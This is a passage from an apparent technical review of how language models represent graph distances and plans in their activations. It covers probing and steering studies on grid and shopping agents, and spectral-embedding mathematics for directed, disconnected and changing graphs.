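
where s′ is the cell that the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the hop distance on the known map. The best move has the highest value.

For example, suppose the agent is at column 1, row 2, counting from 0 at the bottom left, and the goal is at column 3, row 3. The agent has found obstacles in column 2 at rows 2, 3 and 4, so the only way past is lower down. Its three possible moves compare as follows:

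| Move | Manhattan distance afterwards | Steps left on the known map |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 6 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |
| Left | 4 | 6 |

An agent that minimises Manhattan distance would go up, into a dead end, whereas the known map favours going down.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1,200 grids to predict the values of all four moves from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On other grids, the probe ranked a best move first in about 98% or more of states, depending on the model. It also ranked moves correctly in states where Manhattan distance was misleading.

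A second linear probe used the same activation to predict the distance to the goal from every cell of the grid, not only the agent's neighbours. It was much more accurate than Manhattan distance on cells where known obstacles force a detour. So the activation contains something close to a complete table of distances to the goal, like the one the planner in the block puzzle used.

It is less clear that the model computes this table itself. The goal's direction is enough to pick a good move on an open grid, and the prompt states which neighbouring cells have obstacles. A linear rule could combine these facts and get many detours right. Another linear probe recovered 96% to 98% of the known map's cells from the two larger models, so these facts are easily available to any probe. Manhattan distance is a weak baseline because it ignores obstacles. A better one would fit the same linear probe directly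 to the prompt's facts (the agent's cell, the goal's cell and the list of obstacles). If the probe on activations still did better on detours, the model must have done some of the path-finding.

The results look much better than those of Arghal and colleagues for the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the task was easier. The grids were smaller, and the prompt listed obstacles by their coordinates, so the model didn't have to work out positions from a drawing. The map probe also had a separate output for each cell, which avoided the flaw in Arghal and colleagues' linear probe.

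### Why a probe can find what raw distance hides

These results are consistent with the near-zero correlations between vector distance and plan length, because a probe can use just a small part of an activation, while raw distance depends on every coordinate.

Suppose each state's vector has two coordinates. The first is 0.1 times the number of steps to the goal, and the second depends on the order in which the description lists its facts. Let the goal be at (0, 0). State A is two steps away but lists its facts in a different order, which puts it at (0.2, 3). State B is eight steps away and lists its facts in the same order as the goal, which puts it at (0.8, 0). The distances from the goal are:

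| State | Steps to goal | Raw distance | Probe: 10 × first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.01 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0.80 | 8 |

Raw distance places the state that is more steps from the goal closer to it, while the probe's distances are exactly right. Reordering facts moves a vector more than an action does, which suggests that real activations, with their thousands of coordinates, are closer to this example than to a neat map.

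The two studies also looked for distance in different forms. Shlomi and colleagues compared two vectors from separate texts, so they could detect plan length only as a distance between the vectors. Luo and colleagues read a set of numbers from a single vector, which the model had computed with the goal in its context. An activation can encode that four steps remain without being four units away from any other activation.

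The studies also used different problems, so neither result fully explains the other. Both included a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so one could compare them directly by training a probe for plan length on the vectors for the nine planning problems, then testing it on new problems. Success would show that distance was present in those vectors too but hidden, while failure would suggest that they don't contain it in a form a simple probe can use.

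### Correct readouts and wrong moves

The agents often didn't choose the best move, even though it could be read reliably from their activations. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the goal on only 13% of the grids, and the other two models on 55% and 58%. The agents frequently went back and forth between the same cells. Luo and colleagues call this gap between a correct readout and a wrong choice "value–policy dissociation."

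| Model | States with a wrong move | States with a wrong move and a correct readout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% | 34.2% |

The opposite case, a right move with a wrong readout, occurred in at most 1.8% of states. The two columns are almost the same because the probe was nearly always right, so the size of the gap mainly reflects how often the agents chose a wrong move. The gap would be just as large if the probe itself were finding the paths, so the missing baseline matters here too. At the least, the results show that the models had the information needed to choose better moves.

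Some of the moves scored as wrong may also have been reasonable. The researchers counted unexplored cells as free when working out the best move, but the prompt told the agent that an unknown cell is neither free nor an obstacle. An agent that preferred a longer route through cells it had already seen would have been marked wrong. This can't explain the loops, which appeared in 32.5% to 81.2% of runs, depending on the model.

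The same gap appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The shop has no map from which to calculate distances, so Luo and colleagues estimated a product's value by averaging the final rewards from 40 runs in which the model continued after clicking on it. A probe picked the better of two products about 80% of the time, while the models picked it about half the time. In 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, the probe picked the better product and the model chose the worse one. The reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7% of cases.

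Arghal and colleagues reached a different conclusion about wrong moves. They decoded GPT-OSS-20B's map of each maze and worked out the best moves on that map instead of the true one. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent often moved sensibly given an inaccurate map.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the agent's mistakes would be best moves even on a random map. On an open grid, any given move is a best move for a little under half of all possible goal positions. The agent's moves also matched the true maze more often than the decoded one, so the agent must have been using information that the probe missed. This means some of the errors in the decoded map come from the probe rather than the agent.

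The different prompts may explain the rest of the disagreement. An agent can easily get the map wrong when it has to read a large drawn maze, but this is hard to do with a small grid and a written list of obstacles, so most mistakes on the grid must happen after the model has formed its map. Luo and colleagues took the readout from GPT-OSS-20B before it began to reason, so the model could have lost the correct ranking while reasoning, much as the decoded map became less accurate during reasoning in the other study.

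### Two ways to steer towards the better move

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the agents act on the values. The obvious method is to push the activation in the direction that the probe reads. If the probe predicts the four remaining distances as Wh + b, the smallest edit that changes them by δ is

Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ,

assuming that WWᵀ has an inverse. This edit changed the readout by design but had little effect on the models' choices at any layer.

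Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, starts from changes that occur naturally. The researchers took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one newly seen cell was free in one and an obstacle in the other. For each pair, they recorded the change in the activation, Δh, and the change in the four predicted distances, Δv. They then found the matrix B that minimises

the sum of |Δh − BΔv|² over all pairs, plus a penalty on large entries in B.

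To change the values by δ, they add Bδ to the activation.

An example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x = v + n and y = n, where v is a move's value and n is something unrelated, such as the prompt's wording. The best probe is x − y, because n cancels. The smallest edit that raises the probe's readout by 1 adds ½ to x and subtracts ½ from y. But an actual increase of 1 in v adds 1 to x and leaves y unchanged, so Natural Value Transport would learn that edit. If later layers read only x, the probe's edit has half the effect of a real change. It also alters y, which the model may use for something else.

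Natural Value Transport shifted the models' preferences towards the better move more consistently than the probe's direction did, mainly in late layers. Scaling the probe's edit to match the size of Natural Value Transport's edit helped at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern. Random directions of the same size, and versions of B that scrambled the link between values and activations, didn't consistently reproduce the effect either. The choice of direction therefore matters, and a probe can read a distance from a different direction than the one the model uses. This may be one reason why probe-based edits sometimes have no effect in other studies.

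However, the learned direction may encode more than distance. The paired prompts differ in whether a cell is an obstacle, so the edit may partly convey information that a particular path is blocked. The model could respond to that without comparing distances. Prompt pairs that move the goal but keep the obstacles fixed would help separate the effect of distance from that of a blocked path.

Finally, the researchers used a probe to choose the better move at each step and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. Out of 100 new grids, the smaller Qwen model solved 30, up from 14, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64, up from 58, and the larger Qwen model solved 68, up from 59. Average rewards in WebShop also rose for all three models. The larger Qwen model improved the most, from 0.358 to 0.452.

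The gains of six and nine grids are small enough that chance could explain much of them, but the gain of 16 is more convincing. All three are modest given the probe's accuracy, since an agent that simply followed the probe would rarely make a wrong move. The edits for the two Qwen models were very strong. They were meant to change the gap between two moves by 12.5 steps, although no two cells on an open five-by-five grid are more than eight steps apart. The models may therefore have been responding to activations outside their normal range.

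### How far ahead models encode their plans

An agent with a distance map can choose its moves one at a time, so evidence that a model encodes only its next few moves doesn't rule out such a map. A model could also encode a long plan without representing any distances.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead models look without training a probe to predict anything in particular. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes, then calculated how much the code for the text so far reveals about the code for later text. This quantity, mutual information, is

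I(A; B) = the sum of p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] over all pairs of codes a and b,

where p(a, b) is the probability that codes a and b occur together. It is zero if the two codes are independent.

When a task required looking ahead, as some path-finding problems do, the activations before the first output token shared information with tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, they shared information mostly with the next token. The models also retained information about correct continuations they didn't write, which a planner would need to compare routes. But two codes can share information simply because both depend on the same prompt, so the measure doesn't show that the model uses the early information to produce the later text.

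In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the final answer in models' activations while the models wrote out their reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the test tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a string contained an even or odd number of a given digit. A probe's accuracy stayed around chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped above 90%. On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the probes found some early signs of the answer, but these became reliable only near the end.

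In another of their tasks, the prompt lists directed edges that form either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and the model has to say whether there is a path between two given nodes. This tests only whether the distance between the nodes is finite or infinite. The probe could not decode the answer until the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way round a ring. Without written reasoning, the models' answers were close to random.

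So these models followed the edges one at a time in their text and did not compute even this much about the graph in advance. Models may have been able to compute more in their activations on the five-by-five grids, because most distances there are close to the Manhattan distance. A ring whose edges appear in random order has no such shortcut, and checking whether two nodes are connected can take as many steps as there are edges between them.

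## Graphs with loops, repeated edges, directions or separate parts

Nearly all the layouts described so far come from simple connected graphs. Park and colleagues used a square grid, a hexagonal lattice and a ring, and Cohen and colleagues designed Spectral Line Navigation only for simple, connected, undirected graphs. Planning problems often produce graphs that lack these properties. A robot that pushes against a wall stays where it is, two different actions can have the same result, some actions, such as cracking an egg, can't be undone, and sometimes no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Each of these can stop spectral coordinates from reflecting hop distance, and some leave no sensible label for a probe to predict.

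### Self-loops

A self-loop doesn't change any hop distance, because a shortest path never visits the same node twice. It doesn't change the Laplacian L = D − A either, as von Luxburg (2007) points out in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. The loop adds 1 to the node's diagonal entry in A and 1 to its degree in D, and these cancel as long as both matrices count the loop the same way. Some textbooks count a loop twice in the degree because both its ends touch the node. If A still counts it once, the loop adds 1 to the diagonal of L, which has the same effect as an edge to an extra node fixed at 0.

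A self-loop does change the normalised Laplacian, which divides by the nodes' degrees. One common version is I − D⁻¹A, where D⁻¹A holds the probabilities of a random walker's next move. On a path of three nodes, its first non-constant eigenvector is −1, 0, 1, so the gaps between neighbouring nodes are equal. If the first node gets a self-loop, a walker there stays put half the time, and the eigenvector becomes −0.81, 0.31, 1. The gaps are now 1.12 and 0.69, although neighbouring nodes are still one hop apart. The commute time between the two ends rises from 8 steps to 10, but their effective resistance remains 2 because no current flows around the loop.

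Self-loops can also be useful. Ye and colleagues add one to every node before testing which nodes are connected. Without loops, the k-th power of A counts walks of exactly k steps, so on a grid its entry for two neighbours is zero whenever k is even. With loops, a walk can stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k hops apart. *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs* (Chung, 2005) uses "lazy" walks, which stay put half the time, to prevent a walk from cycling through the nodes periodically. Self-loops also smoothed the layouts of the memorised rings in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' work.

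In a random-walk prompt, a self-loop appears as a word that sometimes follows itself. If the map in the activations comes from mixing each word with the one before it, as Arditi proposes, loops should make the map fainter. On a six-node ring, one round of mixing multiplies the patterns that form the hexagon by 1.5 and the next two patterns by 0.5. If every node has a loop that the walk takes a third of the time, these factors become 1.67 and 1. The ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.67, though the hop distances are unchanged.

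A probe that predicts edges from distances, like Matsutani and colleagues', can't detect loops. Every node is at distance 0 from itself, so the probe has to predict a loop at every node or at none. Finding loops would require a separate probe that reads one node's activation at a time.

### Repeated edges

Two doors between the same two rooms give a graph with a repeated edge. Hop distances stay the same, but the Laplacian now has a 2 where it would have had a 1, and the Dirichlet energy becomes

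the sum of w(u, v) (f(u) − f(v))² over all pairs of neighbours,

where w(u, v) is the number of edges between u and v. A difference across a doubled edge costs twice as much, so the lowest-energy layout pulls its endpoints together. For a path of three nodes with its first edge doubled, L is

```
 2  −2   0
−2   3  −1
 0  −1   1
```

Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 3 − √3, or about 1.268, and the nodes' coordinates are −0.732, −0.268 and 1. The two pairs of neighboring nodes are therefore 0.464 and 1.268 apart, although each pair is separated by one hop. A probe trained on hop distances would have the label 1 for both pairs.

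Effective resistance shrinks in the same way, because two parallel one-ohm edges have a resistance of half an ohm. With enough repeated edges, a node that is more hops away can have the lower resistance. Suppose a room has one door to a cupboard and three doors to a hall, and the hall has three doors to a garden. The garden is two hops from the room and the cupboard is one, but the resistance from the room is 2/3 ohm to the garden and 1 ohm to the cupboard.

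A random walk on a simple graph also repeats edges in the text, and a long walk crosses each edge about equally often. The usual experiments therefore don't show whether activations reflect the number of hops between two words or the number of times they appeared together. A walk that favours certain edges would separate the two explanations. Under neighbour mixing, the words joined by favoured edges would move closer together, while a layout of hop distances would stay the same.

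Researchers who care about the number of moves can merge the copies of an edge before computing distances. Treating travel costs like repeated edges causes a problem, because a high weight in the Laplacian pulls two nodes together, while a high travel cost keeps them apart. Using 1 divided by the cost as the weight fixes this, and the resistance of a single route then equals its total cost.

### One-way edges and quasimetrics

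On a one-way ring A → B → C → D → A, it takes one step to get from A to B and three to get back. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so the best single value is 2, which is wrong by one step each way. In a ring of n nodes, the error for neighboring nodes is at least (n − 2)/2 in one direction or the other.

A quasimetric is a distance that need not be the same in both directions. It is zero from a point to itself, satisfies the triangle inequality and may be infinite. According to *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016), the quasimetrics on finite sets are exactly the shortest-path distances of finite directed graphs, whose edges may have different lengths.

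Vectors can store these distances exactly if one compares them with an asymmetric formula instead of a straight line. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, use

d(u, v) = the largest of the differences vᵢ − uᵢ, or 0 if all of them are negative.

Only increases from u to v count, so swapping the vectors can change the answer. To fit a given graph, let each node's coordinates be minus its distances to every node. For the one-way ring, these are:

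| Node | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| B | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

From A to B, the coordinates change by −3, 1, 1 and 1, so the distance is 1. From B to A, they change by 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the distance is 3. The method works for every finite quasimetric without infinite distances because, by the triangle inequality, d(x, z) − d(y, z) is at most d(x, y), and choosing z = y gives exactly d(x, y).

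A probe could use the same formula by applying several linear readouts to the signed difference between two activations and keeping the largest result. Existing probes generally discard the sign. Zhong and colleagues predict distance from absolute differences, so their probe always predicts the same distance from u to v as from v to u. This did no harm in their proof graphs, because they left out pairs with no directed path between them and each remaining pair had a path in only one direction. The probe in *H-Probes* (2026) projects activations into five dimensions by default and compares straight-line distances with distances in a tree. The tree's edges have no direction, so this probe doesn't test direction either.

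Wang and Isola tested how much asymmetry matters on a graph of 685,230 web pages and their 7.6 million links. They trained networks to predict the number of clicks from one page to another, starting from precomputed vectors for the pages. For the distance from page u to page v, their method takes the interval from u's value to v's in each coordinate where v's is higher, and measures how much of the number line each group of these intervals covers. When a path existed between the pages, this method was off by 1.3 clicks on average, compared with 2.1 for networks with no constraint on the form of the distance and 7.5 for the best symmetric distance. So a flexible probe might recover directed distances from activations without a quasimetric formula, but a symmetric probe is at a serious disadvantage.

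They dealt with unreachable pages by training on 0.9 raised to the power of the distance, which turns an infinite distance into 0. For unreachable pairs, their basic version predicted an average of 118 clicks, and the best symmetric distance predicted 54. Both predictions are close enough to the target of 0 for training, since even 0.9⁵⁴ is only 0.003.

### Laplacians for directed graphs

On a directed graph, D − A isn't symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex and its eigenvectors needn't be perpendicular. The energy argument that justifies spectral embeddings therefore doesn't apply. Researchers have tried several replacements.

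Chung starts from a random walker that follows the arrows. Let P hold the probabilities of each move, and let Φ have on its diagonal the share of time the walker spends at each node in the long run. Chung's Laplacian is

L = Φ − (ΦP + PᵀΦ)/2.

This symmetric matrix is the ordinary Laplacian of an undirected graph whose edges are weighted by how often the walker uses them, averaged over both directions. On a one-way ring all the weights are equal, so the matrix is identical to the one for a two-way ring. Its eigenvectors place the nodes at the corners of a regular polygon but don't show the direction of the edges.

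The method also requires a path from every node to every other. If a walker can crack an egg but not make it whole again, its long-run share of time with a whole egg is zero, and every edge before the cracking gets zero weight. A similar problem can arise even in graphs that meet this condition. In one of Chung's examples, a walker at any node but the last is equally likely to move to the next node on a ring or return to the start. It spends half as much time at each node as at the one before, and so about a thousandth as much at the eleventh node as at the first. Edges far from the start therefore have almost no influence on the energy.

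The magnetic Laplacian keeps the direction of each edge by using complex numbers, which one can picture as clock hands. Following an edge forwards turns the hand by 360q degrees, where q is a parameter called the potential, and following it backwards turns the hand by the same angle the other way. The matrix equals its own conjugate transpose, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors are perpendicular, though their entries are complex.

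Huang, Wang and Li (2024) prove in *What Are Good Positional Encodings for Directed Graphs?* that the coordinates from a single potential don't determine the shortest-path distance. The one-way ring shows why. With q = 1/8, each forward step turns the hand by 45 degrees. If we ignore the arrows, A has two two-step routes to C. The route through B goes forwards twice and turns the hand by 90 degrees, while the route through D goes backwards twice and turns it by −90 degrees. The two hands cancel, so the total is zero, the same as if there were no route.

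A second potential resolves the ambiguity. Let a, b and c be the numbers of two-step routes from A to C with zero, one and two forward steps. With q = 0 the hands don't turn, so the total is a + b + c = 2. With q = 1/8, the total is b + i(c − a) = 0, where i is the square root of −1. The only solution is b = 0 and a = c = 1. Since c = 1, one route follows the arrows both times, so C is two steps from A. In general, ⌈L/2⌉ + 1 different potentials are enough to recover these counts for all routes of up to L steps. The shortest-path distance is then the smallest number of steps in any all-forward route.

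Huang and colleagues trained neural networks to predict shortest-path distances in random directed graphs from these coordinates. They trained on graphs of up to 63 nodes and tested on larger ones, with these typical (root-mean-square) errors in steps:

| Coordinates | Graphs without directed cycles | Graphs that can have them |
|---|---|---|
| Directions ignored | 0.36 | 2.07 |
| One potential, tuned | 0.12 | 1.53 |
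| Several potentials | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The networks in the table process the coordinates in a way that arbitrary rotations of the eigenvectors don't affect. A network given the raw coordinates from several potentials instead had an error of 1.71 on graphs that can have cycles, so having the information in the coordinates wasn't enough. The researchers left out unreachable pairs, so the results don't show whether a network could have identified them.

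Neighbour mixing in a language model would produce neither a quasimetric nor a magnetic layout. In a walk on a one-way ring, the word before B is always A, so B's average activation would be roughly its own vector plus A's. If the original vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the averages for neighbours on the ring end up √2 apart and those for all other pairs 2 apart. These distances are the same in both directions. The activations still contain the direction, because B's average includes A's original vector but A's average doesn't include B's. Plots of principal components, however, would show an ordinary ring.

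### Separate parts

If a graph has separate parts, the distance between nodes in different parts is infinite. Von Luxburg explains that the Laplacian splits into one block for each connected component, and each block has one zero eigenvalue. Each remaining eigenvector can be chosen to be zero at every node outside a single component.

These zeros mislead anyone who measures distances between coordinates. Take a path of four nodes, 1 to 4, beside a path of two nodes, 5 and 6. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0.586, 2, 2 and 3.414. The eigenvector for 0.586 is the Fiedler vector of the longer path with two zeros added:

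| Node | Coordinate | Hops from node 2 | Distance from node 2 in this coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 1 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.271 | 1 | 0.541 |
| 4 | −0.653 | 2 | 0.924 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 0.271 |
| 6 | 0 | infinite | 0.271 |

Nodes 5 and 6 are closer to node 2 than either of its neighbours is, even though no path leads from node 2 to them. They are also at the same point, although they are one hop apart.

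Using effective resistance doesn't automatically fix this. The formula divides by each eigenvalue, so a zero eigenvalue correctly makes the resistance between parts infinite. But standard software often computes resistances with a pseudoinverse, which skips zero eigenvalues. The software would then give a resistance of 0.625 between nodes 2 and 5, less than the resistance of 1 between node 2 and each of its neighbours. Steinerberger's method has a similar problem. If node 1 is the goal, the smallest eigenvalue after deleting it is 0, and its eigenvector is constant on nodes 5 and 6 and zero everywhere else, so it gives nodes 2, 3 and 4 no direction to follow.

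The usual scores for activations, such as the two that Lepori and colleagues use, also fail when a graph has separate parts. The normalised Dirichlet energy is zero, the best possible score, if all the nodes of each part sit at a single point and different parts sit at different points. But this layout contains no information about distances within a part.

The correlation between vector distance and hop distance can only be computed if every pair has a finite distance. Suppose a researcher replaces infinity with 10 in the six-node example. A layout that puts each part at a single point then has a correlation of 0.99, because eight of the fifteen pairs are unreachable and their label of 10 is much larger than the distances within each part. If the researcher leaves those eight pairs out instead, the correlation no longer measures the separation between the parts, so a layout that puts nodes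 5 and 6 directly on top of nodes 2 and 3 could have a perfect correlation. A probe trained with either approach would have the same weakness.

There are several ways around this:

- **Embed each part separately.** Every part gets its own spectral embedding, and researchers compare distances only within parts. Nodes 5 and 6 then no longer coincide.
- **Keep the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues.** These act as labels for the parts, but their scale matters. At their normal length, they put node 5 at 0.907 from node 2, farther than nodes 1 and 3 but still closer than node 4, at 0.924. Doubling them puts every unreachable pair at least 1.75 apart, while the farthest reachable pair is 1.31 apart.
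- **Probe reachability first.** One probe predicts whether a path exists, and another predicts distance for pairs that have one. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its analysis of planning on directed graphs, with one matrix for edges and another for reachability.

The last method also works for directed graphs, where there may be a path from A to B but none from B to A. It requires a separate score for each probe, because a distance score on reachable pairs doesn't measure how well the method handles unreachable ones.

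### Learning which nodes are connected

To plan with any of these layouts, a model must also be able to learn which nodes are reachable. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on one directed graph at a time. Each training example was a pair of nodes, labeled with whether a path led from the first to the second. They then tested the models on pairs not seen in training.

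Some of the graphs were grids, with edges pointing one way in each dimension, and others were sets of separate one-way chains. On two-dimensional grids of 50 to 800 nodes, test accuracy approached 100%. With ten chains, it was about 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100 nodes, and approached 100% only for 200 nodes or more. On 100-node graphs, the models did well with one or five chains but got worse as the number of chains rose to 10, 15 and 20. Larger models did better on grids but not on chains.

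Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to how easily each graph fits into a few dimensions. They call a graph a k-dimensional grid graph if each node can be given k coordinates such that a path leads from u to v exactly when each of v's coordinates is at least as high as the corresponding coordinate of u. A model that learned such coordinates could answer every question by comparing them. They point out that the chains A → B → C and D → E → F can't fit into one dimension, because any two nodes on a line are in order but no path connects the two chains.

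But two dimensions are enough:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates rise along each chain. Between the chains, one coordinate rises and the other falls, so no path exists in either direction. This works for any number of chains if the first coordinate ranks them in one order and the second in the reverse order. Ten separate chains are therefore a two-dimensional grid graph by Roy and Saparov's definition, and the models' difficulty must be in learning the coordinates.

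The amount of training data may explain much of that difficulty. Short chains have far fewer reachable pairs than a grid of the same size:

| Graph | Reachable pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chains of 5 nodes | 100 | about 60% |
| Ten chains of 10 nodes | 450 | about 80% |
| Five chains of 20 nodes | 950 | close to 100% |
| Ten chains of 20 nodes | 1,900 | close to 100% |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 2,925 | close to 100% |

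The smallest graph has only 60 reachable pairs more than one hop apart, and Roy and Saparov describe moving 40 such pairs into the test set. They suggest that the short chains provided too little data. Comparing chains and grids with equal numbers of reachable pairs would show whether the separate parts themselves cause difficulty.

The 60% accuracy is also lower than the 67% that always answering "no" would score. By their description, the test set consisted of 40 reachable pairs, the same 40 pairs reversed, and 40 pairs from different chains.

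### When training rewards a shortcut

Ye and colleagues' simplified transformers receive a new graph each time and, with L layers, can detect connections of up to 3ᴸ edges. The researchers also proved that every such model without negative weights gets some graph with a shortest path of 3ᴸ + 1 edges wrong. Trained models matched the theory. A two-layer model was more than 99% accurate for pairs of nodes up to nine edges apart and unreliable beyond that.

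The models could represent a solution but did not necessarily learn it. Two-layer standard transformers trained on random 20-node graphs solved new random graphs almost perfectly, but they got almost no graphs right when the graphs were made of two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every two nodes share an edge). The chains had ten nodes each, so their longest path of nine edges was within the limit. The score is strict, since one mistake among the 190 pairs makes the whole graph count as wrong, but the contrast with the random graphs is still large.

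The researchers traced the failure to two competing mechanisms inside the simplified model. One multiplies the adjacency matrix by itself, which follows real paths and never connects separate parts. The other counts each node's edges and predicts a connection when both nodes have many. This shortcut works on most random graphs because their well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large component. But in two separate cliques of ten, every node has nine neighbours, so the shortcut also predicts a connection between the 100 pairs of nodes that lie in different cliques.

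The training data determines which mechanism dominates. If a training graph contains connected nodes more than 3ᴸ edges apart, the model can't find the path between them by multiplying matrices, so only the shortcut reduces its error. When the paths are short enough, the shortcut offers no such benefit, and it raises the error on graphs with separate parts by predicting false connections. Removing graphs with longer paths from the training data led two-layer standard transformers to solve the separate chains. Training only on very short paths worked less well because the models failed to extend the method to longer ones.

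These models can recognise separate parts without giving nodes positions. The matrix entry for two nodes becomes positive once the model has multiplied enough times to cover the distance between them, and it stays at zero if there is no path. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for a one-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output. The transformer combines edges stored in its weights with edges from the prompt, and it needs 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ passes to cover a longest distance of D edges, or five passes for nine edges. It only joins real paths, so it never connects two nodes that have no path between them. The proof uses weights chosen by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

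Older general-purpose models often invented paths between separate parts of a graph. *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for a path between two nodes, or for the answer "no path". On the largest undirected graphs, GPT-4 correctly said that a path existed for 90% to 98% of pairs five hops apart, but recognised that there was no path for only 30% to 34% of pairs in different components. It recognised this for 92% to 100% of pairs when one of the nodes had no edges, probably because such a node never appeared in the list of connections. Current models are far stronger, and these results come from the model's answers, not its activations.

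### Predictions for language model activations

No published study appears to have tested the spectral predictions for self-loops, repeated edges or separate parts in a language model's activations. It is therefore unknown whether unreachable words would end up in the middle of a model's map, as nodes 5 and 6 do in the spectral embedding.

A good first experiment would use two separate six-node rings. One round of neighbour mixing doubles the pattern that separates the rings and multiplies the patterns that form the hexagons by 1.5. If the words' original vectors are unrelated, the first principal component should therefore separate the rings, and the next four should contain the two hexagons. A plot of only the first two components would show two clusters and hide most of the structure inside them.

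After one round of mixing, two words on different rings have a squared distance of 3, the same as two opposite words on one ring. After two rounds, the squared distance is 8.75 for words on different rings and 6.75 for opposite words on one ring. So a large distance between words on different rings wouldn't prove that the model had worked out which words were connected, because repeated mixing alone would produce it.

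A random walk can't cross from one ring to the other, so the prompt would have to jump between them, and each jump would put two unconnected words side by side. If the model mixes neighbouring words, each jump acts as a weak edge between the rings. In the six-node example, linking the two paths with a hundredth of the normal weight raises the second zero eigenvalue to about 0.0075, and its eigenvector then separates the two paths and encodes almost nothing else. Putting a neutral sentence between the walks and leaving out each walk's first word when averaging activations would reduce this effect.

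## Graphs that change or compete

In the experiments described so far, each graph stayed the same throughout a text. In real planning problems, a door may lock, a road may reopen, or two descriptions of the same place may conflict. Such changes are harder to record in a layout of distances than in a list of edges, because one edge can affect the distance between nodes it doesn't touch.

### Cutting one edge of a ring

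Number the nodes of a six-node ring from 1 to 6 and remove the edge between 6 and 1. The ring becomes a line, and three of its fifteen distances change:

| Pair | Hops on the ring | Hops on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The other twelve pairs | 1 to 3 | unchanged |

A planner that keeps the old distances can get stuck. Suppose it is at node 1 and its goal is node 6. It can only move to node 2, and from there it can go back to node 1 or on to node 3. In the old table, node 1 is one hop from the goal and node 3 is three hops away, so the planner goes back to node 1 and repeats these two moves forever.

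How much removing an edge changes the distances in a graph depends on what other routes exist. Removing one edge from a four-by-four grid lengthens only three or four of the 120 distances between nodes, each by two hops, because a path can always go around an adjacent square. In a tree, there is no other route, so removing an edge makes some distances infinite.

The spectral embedding also changes, but a plot can hide it. The ring's two main eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1, so they can be rotated to line up with the cut:

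| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, ring and line | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second coordinate, ring | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Second coordinate, line | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.56 |

The first coordinate has the same value at nodes 1 and 6, so the edge between them contributed nothing to its energy, and cutting that edge does not change it. The second coordinate becomes the line's Fiedler vector, and its eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.268.

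The line's two coordinates form a horseshoe when plotted together, so node 1 is closer to node 6, five hops away (distance 1.12), than to node 4, three hops away (distance 1.22). The test that compares two planes, where 1 is a perfect match, gives 0.89 for the old ring and the new line. A model whose activations still represented the ring after the cut would therefore score almost as well on the new graph as one whose activations matched the line perfectly.

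### When eigenvectors survive an edit

Suppose the weight of the edge between nodes a and b changes by a small amount ε. Each eigenvector vₖ then picks up a little of every other eigenvector vⱼ. To find how much, write out the eigenvector equation for the edited Laplacian, ignore products of two small quantities, and take the dot product with vⱼ. The amount is

ε (vₖ(a) − vₖ(b)) (vⱼ(a) − vⱼ(b)) / (λₖ − λⱼ).

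An edit therefore has little effect on an eigenvector that barely changes across the edited edge, and a large effect when another eigenvalue is close. On a ring or a square grid, λ₂ and λ₃ are equal, so even a tiny edit can turn the individual axes by a large angle. The plane they span is more stable because its stability depends on the gap to the next eigenvalue, which is 2 on the six-node ring and 0.59 on the four-by-four grid.

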